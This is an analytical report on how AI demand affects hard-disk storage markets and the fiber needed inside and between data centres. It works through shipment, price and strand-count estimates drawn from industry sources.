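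Hard disks had been losing their share of shipped storage capacity to flash since 2008, but that share began to recover in 2024, according to the storage engineer David Rosenthal's blog, DSHR (2026). The disk capacity shipped almost doubled from about 836 EB in 2023, a slump year, to 1,645 EB in 2025.

Seagate shipped 218 EB of storage in the quarter that ended in early July 2026, 34% more than a year earlier. Data centres took 195 EB of this, an increase of 43%. Growth seemed to slow sharply in the following quarter, when shipments were 220 EB, only 21% more than a year earlier, according to *Квартальная выручка Seagate в ЦОД-сегменте подскочила на 63 %* on the Russian trade site ServerNews.

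Most of that slowdown comes from comparing quarters of different lengths. Seagate's previous financial year ended on 27 June 2025, so the quarter to 3 October 2025 had 14 weeks instead of the usual 13 (Seagate, 2026). Shipments per week grew by 30%.

Western Digital, Seagate's main rival, shipped 25% more exabytes of storage in the financial year to July 2026, and 27% more to cloud customers, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026). That year had an extra week, without which total growth would have been about 23%. Revenue grew faster than shipments, by 36%, because the average price per exabyte rose by 8%.

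Prices have since risen faster. RTTNews' *Seagate Q1 Profit Climbs On Higher Revenue; Lifts Dividend* (2026) gives Seagate's revenue for the quarter to October as $4.23 billion, up from $2.63 billion a year earlier. Dividing revenue by shipments gives about $19.20 per terabyte, up 33% from $14.50. Higher prices contributed more to the revenue growth than extra capacity did. By contrast, disk prices fell by an average of 13% a year between 2012 and 2025, based on figures from Lauhoff and Shahidi.

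Manufacturers have responded cautiously. Seagate is keeping the number of drives it makes roughly constant and increasing the capacity of each one. Its finance chief, Gianluca Romano, said in July that the gap between supply and demand had widened over the previous few quarters. As long as the shortage lasts, shipments will reflect how much the factories can make, so extrapolating from them will underestimate how much customers would buy at last year's prices.

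Waiting times and contracts also point to a shortage. Horizon Technology puts the wait for nearline drives at up to two years, although as a dealer it benefits when customers buy early. Seagate has allocated the vast majority of its nearline capacity into 2028 under long-term agreements, and contracts that fix prices and drive types cover all of 2027. Some customers want to plan through 2029 and beyond. Seagate's chief executive, Dave Mosley, said buyers usually pay more than the contract price for any extra capacity its factories produce.

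These agreements are much better evidence than a market forecast, but they depend on a few customers. Three buyers account for 44% of Western Digital's revenue, and the ten largest for 73%, up from 55% in 2024. Large customers have also cut back suddenly before. In 2022, cloud companies delayed orders and used up the drives they had in stock, and Monroe estimates that shipments of business disks fell by 2% that year, after growing by 41% in 2021.

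Some current demand may also have been moved forward from later years. Yezhkova and Seminara (2026), analysts at IDC, find that buyers of complete storage systems are ordering early to avoid further price rises. Because prices have risen so much, customers are spending more for less capacity. Revenue growth in this market is therefore a poor measure of how much more data companies are storing.

IDC's *Enterprise Storage Systems Market Insights* shows how quickly such growth could slow. IDC expects sales of external storage systems, which companies install separately from their servers, to rise by 22.8% in 2026, to $43.4 billion, but by only 4.1% in 2027. It expects prices to stay high until at least late 2027. From 2028, it expects new factories to keep prices from rising further, but not to lower them.

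### Can flash replace disk?

Customers who can't get hard disks can buy flash instead. The most likely substitute is QLC flash, which stores four bits per memory cell, compared with three for the more common TLC. QLC costs less per terabyte but is slower and wears out sooner. Horizon Technology reports that QLC drives are making up for the shortage of disks, and that analysts think they could overtake TLC drives in data centres by 2027.

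Price is one obstacle to replacing disks with flash. Flash cost about 4.4 times as much per terabyte as disk in 2025, and Coughlin expects the ratio to stay above four until at least 2030. Western Digital claims that disks will keep a sixfold advantage, but it no longer sells flash and so has an interest in promoting disks. The ratio fell a little whenever disk prices rose faster than flash prices, so the shortage makes switching to flash more attractive.

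The supply of flash chips probably limits the replacement of disks more than money does. Factories made about 1,000 EB of flash in 2025, including the chips in phones and laptops, according to Lauhoff and Shahidi. Replacing a quarter of the year's disks would have taken 411 EB, or about 41% of that output. At 2025 average prices, the extra cost would have been roughly $21 billion, which large cloud companies could afford, since it is 3% of the $715 billion they plan to invest in 2026. But makers of phones and computers would have had to do without those chips.

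Flash is a different product from the high-bandwidth memory that limits accelerator production, but it is also scarce. Seagate says that tight supply and rising flash prices helped its sales of drives outside data centres. The shortages of disk and flash reinforce each other because customers who can't afford one try to buy the other.

### Larger drives instead of more drives

Since manufacturers aren't making many more drives, growth in disk capacity depends on fitting more data into each one. The main method is heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), in which a laser briefly heats the spot where the drive is writing. The heat lets the drive use a material that reliably holds smaller magnetic regions. By June 2026, HAMR drives made up about 40% of the nearline capacity Seagate shipped.

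Seagate's current generation of hard drives holds up to 44 TB per drive. The next will hold more than 5 TB per disk, or over 50 TB in a ten-disk drive, and Seagate plans to send it to customers for testing in late 2027. Both Seagate and Western Digital hope to sell 100 TB drives by 2030, according to Horizon Technology.

The capacity of the largest drive would have to grow by 23% a year to go from 44 TB in 2026 to 100 TB in 2030. That is close to Seagate's target for total capacity growth, so Seagate could plausibly meet the target without increasing the number of drives if the 100 TB models arrive on time. But the amount of data that fits on a given area of disk has grown by only about 11% a year since around 2010. At that rate, the largest drive in 2030 would hold about 67 TB.

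There are good reasons to expect delays in higher-capacity drives. Seagate once planned 50 TB drives for 2026 and later postponed them to 2028. DSHR notes that HAMR took more than 25 years to develop and began shipping in quantity only in early 2025, 14 years after a laboratory demonstration. Factories also slow down at first when they start making a new model. Mosley told analysts that a lot of invention is still needed.

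Manufacturers can partly make up for a delay by putting more disks in the average drive. Seagate used 15–20% more disks and recording heads in its last financial year without making more drives. This works only until almost every drive has the maximum of about ten disks. After that, a company that fell behind on density would have to build more drives, which requires new factory equipment. Supplying 7 ZB in 2030 would take 70 million drives of 100 TB or 159 million of 44 TB.

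### How much of the growth comes from AI?

Neither Seagate nor Western Digital reports how much of its sales comes from AI. Western Digital attributes its growth first to long-term demand for cloud storage and says AI is also increasing demand. Seagate says cloud customers' need for storage led its growth in the 2026 financial year and AI amplified it. When asked how much demand came from saved context and from robots and vehicles, Seagate's chief executive, Dave Mosley, said both were in their "very, very early days".

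The estimates above give a rough upper limit on how much direct uses of AI contributed to the growth in disk shipments. Annual shipments rose by 809 EB between 2023 and 2025. If companies had bought disks in 2025 for all 74 EB of training data, conversations, context and generated media, those disks would account for 9% of the increase, or 27% with three copies of everything. The true share is probably lower, because some of this data sits on flash and the assumptions about its volume are generous.

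Past growth also suggests that the cloud would have needed many more disks even without the AI boom. Shipments of business disks grew by an average of 29% a year from 2010 to 2022, according to Monroe. Western Digital's cloud shipments grew no faster in its latest financial year, at 27%. Ogus's forecast, in which growth comes from the cloud and doesn't depend on generative AI, implies about 1.3 ZB of new cloud storage in 2025. That is close to the roughly 1.4 ZB of disks that data centres received that year, if Seagate's mix of customers is typical.

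Prices are better evidence of a change. They rose while shipments were growing at a normal rate, which means customers wanted more than the usual increase. AI is a likely cause, but so are customers' early orders and manufacturers' decision not to build more drives. Cloud companies may also have started deleting less because old data could be useful for training. Seagate says customers are keeping and reusing more data, but they may never train a model on some of the data they keep for AI.

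Sensor recordings from cars and robots could shift the balance before 2030. If 10 million of these machines each worked two hours a day and recorded one gigabyte per minute, they would produce about 438 EB a year, more than a quarter of the capacity of all the disks shipped in 2025. The storage needed would depend on how much of that data the operators keep.

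## How much fiber does an AI data centre need inside?

An AI cluster needs roughly one to three miles of fiber per accelerator, counting every strand separately and assuming that links average 50 to 100 metres. Most published figures come from companies that sell fiber, and some are much higher than this. Outsiders can check them fairly well by counting the links in the switch layouts that engineers publish.

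### Why accelerators need so many links

In an ordinary server hall, most servers answer separate requests and seldom all send data at once, so operators save money by giving the upper parts of the network less capacity than the servers could fill. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators work through each step together, exchange results and wait for the slowest transfer. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow et al., 2026) describes a run on 50,000 GPUs at OpenAI in which one transceiver briefly failed. The failure disrupted the links of only three machines in use, but it slowed the whole run by about 25% for a minute.

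Congestion also slows every accelerator in the run, so engineers often build a non-blocking network, in which any half of the accelerators can send data to the other half at full speed. They arrange the switches in layers. Each first-layer switch connects half its ports to accelerators and half to the second layer, which may connect to a third.

### Counting the strands

Araujo and colleagues work out a network for 100,000 GPUs that each send 800 gigabits per second. The switches they consider have 64 ports at that speed. If a switch has *p* ports, the largest non-blocking networks are:

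- Two layers: p² ÷ 2 = 64² ÷ 2 = 2,048 GPUs
- Three layers: p³ ÷ 4 = 64³ ÷ 4 = 65,536 GPUs

Neither is big enough. Araujo and colleagues therefore split each 800-gigabit link into eight 100-gigabit links, each connected to a separate network. The same switch then has 512 slower ports, and two layers can connect 512² ÷ 2 = 131,072 GPUs. This takes two-thirds as many optical parts as a three-layer network. The design in *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) also uses parallel networks to avoid an extra layer.

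Each accelerator needs one full-speed link to the first layer of switches. That layer needs as much capacity upwards as downwards, which adds a second link per accelerator. A third layer adds a third link. An 800-gigabit link commonly uses 16 strands of fiber, one for each of its eight lanes in each direction. Splitting the link doesn't change the total.

*How to Build a Multi-POD Cluster with a Leaf-Spine-Core Architecture* (2026), from Corning, a large American fiber maker, describes a design that supports this count. It connects 1,152 GPUs at 400 gigabits per second, using 64 cables of 144 strands in each of the first two layers and 72 cables of 128 strands in the third. Each layer therefore has 9,216 strands, or eight per GPU, which is half the count above for half the speed.

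| 100,000 accelerators at 800 gigabits | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Links per accelerator | 2 | 3 |
| Strands per accelerator | 32 | 48 |
| Total strands | 3.2 million | 4.8 million |
| Fiber miles, links averaging 50 metres | 99,000 | 149,000 |
| Fiber miles, links averaging 100 metres | 199,000 | 298,000 |

The three-layer column assumes switches with more than 64 ports. The choice of transceiver affects the totals even more than the number of layers does. Some transceivers send several colours of light down the same strand and need only two strands per link. Using them would reduce every total by seven-eighths.

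Many real networks have fewer links than this. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta network for more than 100,000 GPUs in which the top layer has only 1/2.8 of full capacity, which cuts the number of full-speed links per GPU from 3 to about 2.4. The top layer of Meta's previous network had even less, at one-seventh of full capacity.

A non-blocking network also has more capacity in some directions than language-model training uses, according to *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026). Google's TPU v4 system instead connects 4,096 chips in a three-dimensional grid, which 48 optical switches can rearrange for each job. But the table leaves out the separate networks that connect a cluster to storage and users.

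### Checking the published figures

Microsoft says its Fairwater site in Wisconsin will connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs with enough fiber to circle the Earth 4.5 times, or about 112,000 miles. For 200,000 GPUs on a two-layer network, the average link would be only 28 metres long. That is possible, since Microsoft stacked the GPUs on two floors to keep the links short, according to the supercomputing engineer Lockwood.

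But Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin* calls a similar length, four times around the Earth, "fiber cable". If Microsoft is measuring the length of cable and each cable has 16 strands, 112,000 miles of it would contain 1.8 million miles of fiber.

Corning's chief executive, Wendell Weeks, gave CNBC a much larger number, 8 million miles of fiber, for Meta's data centre in Louisiana, according to a copy of the story on Ubiratã Online (2026). The site is due to reach 5 GW, which could power 2 million accelerators at 2.5 kW each, the figure Epoch AI's method gives for Nvidia's B200. For that many accelerators, the assumptions in the table would give 2 to 6 million miles.

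Weeks's figure of 8 million miles works out to four miles per accelerator. A three-layer network would need that much fiber if its links averaged 134 metres. That average is high but not absurd for a campus with several buildings, and some of the fiber may serve storage, ordinary servers or future expansion. If Meta installs newer chips that each draw more power, the site will hold fewer of them, and Weeks's figure will be harder to explain.

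Suppliers and the trade press also compare AI equipment with ordinary equipment, and their multiples vary widely:

- 李, in *康宁签下Verizon数十亿美元光纤长单，AI需求从芯片层外溢至电信运营商*, reports Corning's claim that an AI node needs about 16 times as much fiber as a traditional switch.
- The headline figure in Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers require 36 times more fiber* compares AI data centres with designs that use standard servers.
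- Wirenet's *Corning's $6 Billion Meta Fiber Deal Signals Capacity Crunch* says AI sites can need two to four times as much as conventional hyperscale ones.

How much more fiber an AI rack needs depends on the ordinary rack it is compared with. A rack of 72 GPUs with 16 strands each has 1,152 strands leaving it. In many ordinary racks, copper connects the servers to a switch in the same rack, and only that switch needs fiber. The AI rack needs 18 times as many strands if that switch has 64, and 36 times as many if it has 32. The multiple should be much lower for whole data centres, because large conventional sites already have a lot of fiber between their switches.

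Transceiver shipments give a rough check on the worldwide total. The market-research firm TrendForce expects manufacturers to ship nearly 63 million transceivers of 800 gigabits or more in 2026, up from 24 million in 2025, according to LEDinside's *AI Data Centers Ignite a Laser Shortage Wave*. Each link needs two. With 16 strands per link and an average length of 50 metres, they would use:

31.5 million links × 16 strands × 50 metres = about 25 million fiber-kilometres.

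TrendForce puts world fiber demand in 2026 at 577 million kilometres, according to Asianet Newsable's *GLW, VZ, COHR In Focus As AI Fiber Shortage Drives Prices Higher* (2026). TrendForce attributes 18–20% of that, or 104–115 million kilometres, to data centres. The fast links would therefore account for less than a quarter of data-centre demand. Much of the rest probably goes into slower links, spare strands and the longer cables between buildings and sites.

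### Where copper still works

Most of the data that accelerators exchange at the highest speeds still travels over copper. In Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, each GPU can send 7.2 terabits per second to the others in the rack, nine times the speed of an 800-gigabit link out of the rack. The rack contains about two miles of copper cable, according to Fierce Network's *Corning wants to cut copper out of the data center*. Copper is cheap over such short distances and needs no transceivers.

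Electrical signals weaken as they travel, and they weaken faster at higher speeds. A simple copper cable carrying 100 gigabits per second on each pair of wires works over only about two metres. Amplifiers and error correction can extend the distance, but they use more power and add delay. Corning's head of research, Claudio Mazzali, told investors that optics would be cheaper and more energy-efficient once a group of GPUs spread over more than ten racks and needed links longer than 30 metres.

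Chip designers also want to shorten the copper inside the equipment. Co-packaged optics places the parts that convert signals to light beside the processor or switch chip, instead of in a plug at the edge of the box. This adds little fiber outside a switch that already uses optical links. Replacing the copper connections within a group of GPUs with optical ones would add much more.

Nvidia's planned Vera Rubin Ultra NVL576 system will join eight 72-GPU racks with a mixture of copper and optics. Converge Digest's *Corning CEO Outlines CPO and NPO for Scale-Up, Scale-Out AI* (2026) gives Corning's calculation of how much fiber such a system could need. With 200-gigabit lanes, the connections to the rest of the cluster take 16 strands per GPU. Replacing all the copper between the 576 GPUs with fiber would add 144 strands per GPU, for a total of 160. Corning's CEO, Wendell Weeks, said the real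 system would fall between 16 and 160.

The tenfold increase counts only the strands that leave each GPU. Including the second layer of the wider network, the total per GPU would rise 5.5 times, from 32 strands to 176. The new links would also be shorter than the others. If they averaged 10 metres and the others 50, total fiber per GPU would grow from 1.6 to about 3.0 kilometres. Even a complete switch to optics would therefore only roughly double the length of fiber, though sales of connectors and other optical parts would grow much more.

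In its nearer-term forecast, Corning expects the value of optical products per GPU to rise only 30% to 50% by 2028. Part of the reason is that clusters above about 130,000 GPUs may need a third layer of switches, which would add roughly 50%. Both figures match the link count above. Faster chips don't necessarily need more fiber strands, because the lanes get faster too.

CRU, a research firm that follows fiber markets, expects fiber demand from co-packaged optics to pick up considerably in 2029–2030. In *Key takeaways and trends from the OFC 2026 conference*, Balla (2026) explains that the amount of fiber needed will depend on whether designers choose a few fast lanes or many slow ones.

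### Why fiber is scarce

Manufacturers make fiber from a preform, a thick rod of very pure glass. They build the rod from layers of glass with slightly different compositions, which keep light in the centre. Then they heat one end in a tower and pull it into a thin strand, which they coat with plastic. One metre of a rod 15 centimetres thick makes 1,440 kilometres of standard fiber, which is 0.125 millimetres across. Cable makers bundle the strands, often in flat ribbons that technicians can join several at a time.

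聯合新聞網's *2026年光纖現貨報價倍數攀升 資料中心需求短缺恐延續至2028年* (2026), citing TrendForce, reports that expanding preform production takes about 18 to 24 months because manufacturers have to install glass-deposition equipment and then adjust the process. Reopening idle factories is quicker but still takes months, according to CRU's *Optical fibre prices rise as preform availability tightens* (Ali, 2026). The supply of ribbon cable is also limited because the specialised machines that make it are mostly in Japan. Balla reports waits of more than a year for these cables in the United States.

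CRU's price index for standard fiber fell to a record low of 78.6 in March 2025. It reached 107.9 in January 2026 and 263.0 two months later, more than three times the low. AI was only one cause of the rise. *CRU introduces monthly optical fibre price reporting in response to market volatility* (Patidar, 2026) also lists drones that trail a fiber, a rural broadband programme in India, and disrupted supplies of germanium and helium.

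Drones and server rooms both use bend-insensitive fiber, which loses little light when it curves tightly. Chinese factories shifted capacity to this fiber, leaving less for standard telecom fiber. TrendForce expects the average price of bend-insensitive fiber in 2026 to be more than five times its 2025 level. It also forecasts that worldwide fiber supply will fall 180 million kilometres short of demand, and that the shortage will last until at least 2028.

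Forecasts beyond 2026 differ. TrendForce expects data centres' share of fiber demand to reach 30–35% in 2027. If other demand stays flat, that would require data-centre demand to roughly double in one year. CRU expects data-centre demand to grow an average of 20.7% a year from 2025 to 2030, or 2.6-fold over five years, according to the Russian article *860 млн км оптоволокна к 2030 году* (2026). If both firms count the same kinds of fiber, both can be right only if growth slows sharply after 2027. The article gives CRU's forecast of total demand in 2030 as 860 million kilometres, but the figures came through YOFC, a Chinese fiber maker.

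### Who gets the fiber

Large AI companies are paying manufacturers to expand. In January 2026 Meta agreed to buy up to $6 billion of Corning's fiber, cable and connectors through 2030, which will support a larger cable factory in Hickory, North Carolina. An analyst quoted in *A Meta deal just turned this 175-year-old company into a linchpin* (Goldman, 2026) expected the deal to bring Corning close to $1 billion a year once the factory was fully running, which would add up to less than $6 billion by 2030.

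Amazon followed in June with a multibillion-dollar agreement to expand Corning's production in North Carolina. IEEE ComSoc's *Amazon and Corning in Multi-Billion-Dollar Fiber Infrastructure Deal in North Carolina* (2026) adds that Nvidia committed $500 million in May towards three Corning factories, which should raise the company's US fiber output by more than 50%.

Such contracts are stronger evidence of demand than a supplier's forecast, particularly when the customer pays early. Weeks says Corning often asks for cash upfront to help build new capacity, according to Asianet Newsable's *GLW Stock Gains As Corning Tops Q3 Earnings Estimates*. Corning's optical sales in the third quarter of 2026 were $2.38 billion, 44% higher than a year earlier. Because prices had also risen, that increase doesn't show how many more miles of fiber Corning shipped.

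AI companies can easily afford higher fiber prices. 李 reports a price of 85–120 yuan per kilometre for standard fiber in September 2026. At about 7 yuan to the dollar, the bare fiber for a two-layer network of 100,000 accelerators with 50-metre links would cost $2–3 million. At 2.5 kW per accelerator and $40–50 billion per gigawatt, the whole data centre would cost $10–12.5 billion. Bend-insensitive fiber, finished cables and connectors cost much more than bare standard fiber, but a late delivery would probably still hurt the developer more than a high price.

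Telecom companies are more sensitive to price, and Balla finds that some US cable makers have prioritised data-centre orders over federally funded broadband projects. Fiber that meets the projects' "Buy America" rules was largely sold out for 2026, with waits of over 50 weeks. But Corning's Mike O'Day said in March that the industry had enough capacity for the broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Corning Exec Says AI, Broadband Driving Surge in Fiber Demand* (2026). Cheri Beranek, who runs the fiber-equipment maker Clearfield, disagreed and said cables with more than 432 strands were hard to get.

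## How much fiber is needed between data centres?

According to two fiber-industry forecasts, the United States will need about 200 million more fiber miles outside data centres by 2029 or 2030. About half of the new fiber could go along existing routes. Training a single AI model across several sites, an often-cited reason to build these networks, needs little fiber.

### Why new sites need new routes

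Developers increasingly look for power first and then check whether a site has enough fiber, according to Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI*. Established hubs such as Northern Virginia already have many cables, but a rural site beside a power plant may have none with enough capacity. In Corning's *Optical fiber makes artificial intelligence possible*, the company's Mike O'Day expects the number of major US hubs to grow from six to more than twelve by 2030. The new hubs will need fiber links to the old ones and to each other.

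Each data centre needs more than one cable in case digging cuts one. Large operators now want three or four separate routes out of each site, according to the Fiber Broadband Association's *The Underappreciated Need to Enable AI and Data Center Growth* (2025). They also want at least one fairly direct path to another data centre, with a delay of about 5 milliseconds, the time light takes to travel about 1,000 km through fiber. On long routes, the signal needs amplifying about every 50 miles, and each amplifier site needs land, a building and power.

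### From data centres to miles

The association represents the fiber industry and wants faster permits and tax relief for new networks. Its June 2025 paper, based on estimates by the research firm RVA, forecasts that US long-distance routes will grow from 95,000 miles in 2024 to 187,000 in 2029. Fiber miles would increase from 159 million to 373 million.

RVA starts from forecasts that the capacity of hyperscale data centres will at least triple within a few years. It assumes that new sites will keep getting bigger, and arrives at 573 new ones between 2025 and 2029. It then allows 135 miles of new route for each:

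573 sites × 135 miles = 77,355 miles

Another 15,000 miles of new long-haul routes between cities brings the total to 92,355. Short links to individual sites make up 84% of these "new route miles". The 95,000 miles that RVA starts from seem to include only long-haul routes, so the forecast doubling counts short links in the growth but not in the starting figure. Long-haul routes alone would grow by 16%.

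RVA used both calculation and judgement to reach its figure of 135 miles per site. It assumed that 2,152 places to join the main network are scattered at random across the country. On average, the three nearest would be 20, 30 and 37 miles from a randomly chosen site, and bends in the route bring the total to just over 100 miles. Some network companies estimate 50 miles per connection for rural sites, or 150 to 200 miles per site. RVA chose 135 as a compromise, since some new sites will be close to others.

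That allowance for clustering may be too small. According to the IEA, about 60% of the world's data-centre capacity is in clusters, and neighbouring sites can share a trench. The links would total 28,650 miles at 50 miles per site and 114,600 miles at 200 miles per site.

The number of sites is just as uncertain. Berkeley Lab's forecast implies about 87 GW of new grid connections over five years. If RVA's 573 sites shared all of that capacity, they would average about 150 MW each, but developers now often request 1,000 MW or more. At an average of 500 MW, the same capacity would supply 174 sites, which would need about 23,500 miles of links. RVA may be counting individual buildings, several of which could share one campus and its cables.

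RVA converts these plans into fiber miles as follows:

| New fiber, 2025–2029 | Miles of cable | Strands added | Fiber miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cable in empty conduit on existing routes | 39,900 | 1,728 | 69 million |
| Denser cable in place of old cable | 29,925 | 1,328 | 40 million |
| Links to new data centres | 76,581 | 864 | 66 million |
| New long-haul routes | 22,275 | 1,728 | 38 million |
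| Total | 168,681 | | 213 million |

The top row assumes that companies will put cable into an extra 4% of the country's long-haul conduit, the buried pipe that holds the cable. Each additional percentage point would add 17 million fiber miles. RVA does not explain why it chose 4%, and the Fiber Broadband Association acknowledges that exact data for the model are unavailable. A 2026 paper from the association repeats the same totals for 2029, so it is not a second estimate.

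The forecast of 15,000 miles of new long-haul routes looks high. The network company Zayo built about 2,700 miles of entirely new routes in the five years to January 2025, and describes itself as the only company that has built such networks at scale in the past decade. According to Zayo's April 2026 announcement, only 3,000 miles of its current 8,000-mile programme are new routes, while more than 5,000 miles are extra cable along existing ones.

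### What network companies expect

Zayo and its rival Lumen build and lease fiber, while Ciena and Nokia sell the equipment that sends data through it. All four would benefit if customers expected a shortage of bandwidth. Their forecasts also measure different things:

| Source | What it covers | Forecast | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zayo, June 2025 | New US fiber needed by 2030 | 120 million long-haul and 70 million city fiber miles | About 35% for long-haul demand, 20% for city demand |
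| Lumen (2026) | Its own fiber between cities | From 17 million fiber miles in 2025 to 47 million in 2028 | 40% |
| Ciena, early 2025 | Bandwidth between data centres | At least sixfold growth in five years | 43% |
| Nokia's *Global network traffic report* | AI inference traffic between data centres | Growth to 2034 | 20.3% |

Zayo's total of 190 million fiber miles is close to RVA's 213 million, but this agreement only modestly supports either figure because both depend on similar expectations of data-centre growth. Zayo separately forecasts that US data centres will have between 65 and 148 GW of capacity in 2030, so any single figure for fiber should be equally uncertain.

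Ciena's sixfold increase comes from a poll of 1,303 people who plan or buy data-centre equipment. Their answers are a useful guide to what customers expect, but they do not measure traffic. Ciena says network traffic has historically grown by 20–30% a year, which would multiply it by 2.5 to 3.7 in five years.

Nokia expects users' AI traffic to reach 921 exabytes a month in 2034. One request may pass through several data centres, and Nokia counts it on every link, which raises the total between data centres to 3,260 exabytes. The analyst Bubley, in *Nokia Global Network Traffic Report*, objects that Nokia has no pessimistic scenario and leaves out much of the data that cloud companies move within their own networks. Adding a pessimistic scenario would lower the bottom of Nokia's range, and including the missing data would raise its totals.

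At an industry event in May 2025, telecom operators said that AI had barely affected traffic on their networks, except between data centres (Attwood, 2025, *Outside of data-centre interconnect, AI has had a limited impact*).

Current contracts and construction plans cover only part of the fiber in these forecasts. Lumen has nearly $13 billion of contracts for private networks, including one with the AI company Anthropic, and plans to have 58 million fiber miles by 2031. Zayo has about 20 million fiber miles under way. Lumen's additions through 2028 and Zayo's current projects total about 50 million fiber miles. Other companies would have to add more than three times that amount for RVA's forecast to come true.

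### Training one model across several sites

A company that can't get enough power in one place can divide a training run among several sites. The simplest method, data parallelism, gives each site a full copy of the model and a different share of the training data. After each step, the sites exchange their proposed changes to the model's parameters, combine them and update every copy.

Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion parameters and send 2 bytes for each one:

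1 trillion × 2 bytes × 8 bits = 16 terabits per exchange

Sending that in 10 seconds takes 1.6 terabits per second in each direction. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* assumes that a pair of strands carries 64 channels of light at 800 gigabits per second each, or 51.2 terabits per second. The exchange would use about 3% of one pair's capacity. Many long-haul links run at 400 gigabits per second per channel, which would raise the share to about 6%.

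But 10 seconds per exchange is usually too long for a training run. If the sites had to finish each exchange in a quarter of a second, they would need 64 terabits per second, or two fiber pairs.

Epoch AI analyzes a much larger case, in which 23 sites with a combined 10 GW of power train a model with 72 trillion parameters. The sites are near existing gas plants in the eastern United States, and a 4,800 km ring of fiber connects them. They exchange updates every 4.8 seconds, and each exchange sends about 1.1 petabits (1,100 terabits) in each direction along every link. Epoch AI limits each exchange to less than a quarter of a second so that training takes at most 5% longer. That requires 6 petabits per second on each link, or about 120 fiber pairs.

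Epoch AI estimates that this network would cost $410 million, compared with about $240 billion for the data centres and their computers. The estimate is probably much too low because it leaves out the transceivers. The network would need about 345,000 of them, which would cost about $3.5 billion at an assumed $10,000 each. Even with the transceivers included, the network would cost less than 2% as much as the data centres.

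The whole ring would contain about 0.7 million fiber miles, or 0.3% of the growth RVA forecasts. Twenty such networks would need 14 million. Training across sites can't explain a need for 200 million fiber miles unless many companies build much larger networks.

The traffic is enormous by comparison. Averaged over the training run, the ring would carry:

23 links × 2 directions × 1.1 petabits ÷ 4.8 seconds = about 10.5 petabits per second

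Nokia's forecast for AI inference traffic between data centres worldwide in 2034 works out to about 9.9 petabits per second. One very large training run could therefore generate as much traffic between data centres as all AI inference, while needing relatively little fiber.

Better scheduling could further reduce the fiber needed. The 120 pairs would be busy less than 5% of the time. If the sites spread each exchange over the full 4.8 seconds and kept computing meanwhile, about five pairs would be enough, but each site would then be working with slightly outdated parameters.

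### Delay, failures and uneven sites

Extra bandwidth can't remove the delay caused by distance. A signal takes about 24 milliseconds to travel round Epoch AI's ring. This delay matters little if sites exchange updates every few seconds. But some training methods split a single calculation across many accelerators, which need to stay close together because they exchange results far more often.

Sites could exchange updates less often if each processed more data per step. But beyond a certain amount, extra data barely improves each update, so processing it wastes computing power. Epoch AI's example uses a 4.8-second interval because of this limit.

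Failures are a bigger problem. As within a single cluster, every site waits for the slowest, so a broken machine or a cut cable can stop the whole run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Google that avoids much of this waiting. Each group of accelerators trains its own copy of the model and sends a different small part of it at each step, covering the whole model every 24 steps. A central program combines the updates from the groups that are ready and lets the others catch up later.

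In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, a chip failed about every 26 seconds. The new method with eight groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could continue without the failed chips. The resulting models had almost identical average scores on text tests. The new method also needed only about a hundredth of the bandwidth, which would reduce the 1.6 terabits per second in the two-site example to about 16 gigabits per second.

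It is unclear whether this would work as well for a frontier model. The largest model that Douillard and colleagues trained had 9 billion parameters, less than 1% of the trillion in the example, and they simulated the failures rather than running more than a million chips.

Sites with different equipment are also hard to schedule, because the faster ones finish early. Another of the team's tests mixed two generations of Google chips. Waiting for every group reduced useful work to 84%, while the new method kept useful work at 100% with similar test scores. A real operator would also have to plan around power restrictions and repairs at each site.

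AI companies already train models across more than one data centre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, though the distances between the sites are not public. Epoch AI reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites 1,000 km apart.

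GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* reports that Microsoft has linked its AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the company added more than 120,000 fiber miles across the United States in a year for its AI network. These must be miles of individual strands, since the country has only about 95,000 miles of long-haul routes. If all the fiber ran directly between the two sites, it would make about 170 strands, far fewer than a single modern long-haul cable can hold.

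Some of that fiber was also repurposed from cables Microsoft had bought years ago, according to the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. Microsoft uses the network to move different kinds of AI work between sites as well as for training jobs too big for one site, so the network's existence doesn't show how often a single training run spans both sites.

Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this kind of training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* gives 60 megabits per second as a typical home upload speed. At that speed, sending 16 terabits would take about three days. Methods that send less data can help, but Epoch AI considers it unlikely that projects relying on the public internet will gather enough computing power for frontier training this decade.

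Epoch AI expects companies to spread training runs over distant sites only when they can't get enough power for a single large campus. Demand for networks linking distant sites therefore depends partly on how quickly utilities can connect large campuses to the grid.

### New routes or more from the old ones?

Network companies can increase bandwidth by replacing the equipment at the ends of a fiber, pulling more cable through existing conduit or digging a new route. Replacing equipment avoids most of the construction. According to the Fiber Broadband Association, recent upgrades have increased the speed of each long-haul channel from 100 gigabits per second to 400–600.

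A sixfold upgrade would meet the growth in Ciena's survey without any new fiber. But many busy links have already had part of that upgrade, so they have less to gain. Faster channels also take up more of the range of light that a fiber can carry, so fewer of them fit. There is also a physical limit to how much data one fiber can carry.

Existing routes still have plenty of room for new cable. RVA estimates that 60% of US long-haul conduit is empty. Filling about a fifth of that empty conduit with 1,728-strand cable would supply all 213 million fiber miles in RVA's forecast, if the conduit were in the right places. Converge Digest reports that new Corning cable can fit two to four times as many strands into the same conduit.

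Lumen has relied heavily on this approach. For its first $8.5 billion of private-network contracts, it used empty conduit that had been in the ground for 25 years, according to Lightwave's *Lumen plans to redefine enterprise networking*. By September 2025, it had pulled new cable along more than 3,200 miles of existing routes, according to Lightwave's *Lumen's CEO says its NaaS and PCF platforms offer a return*.

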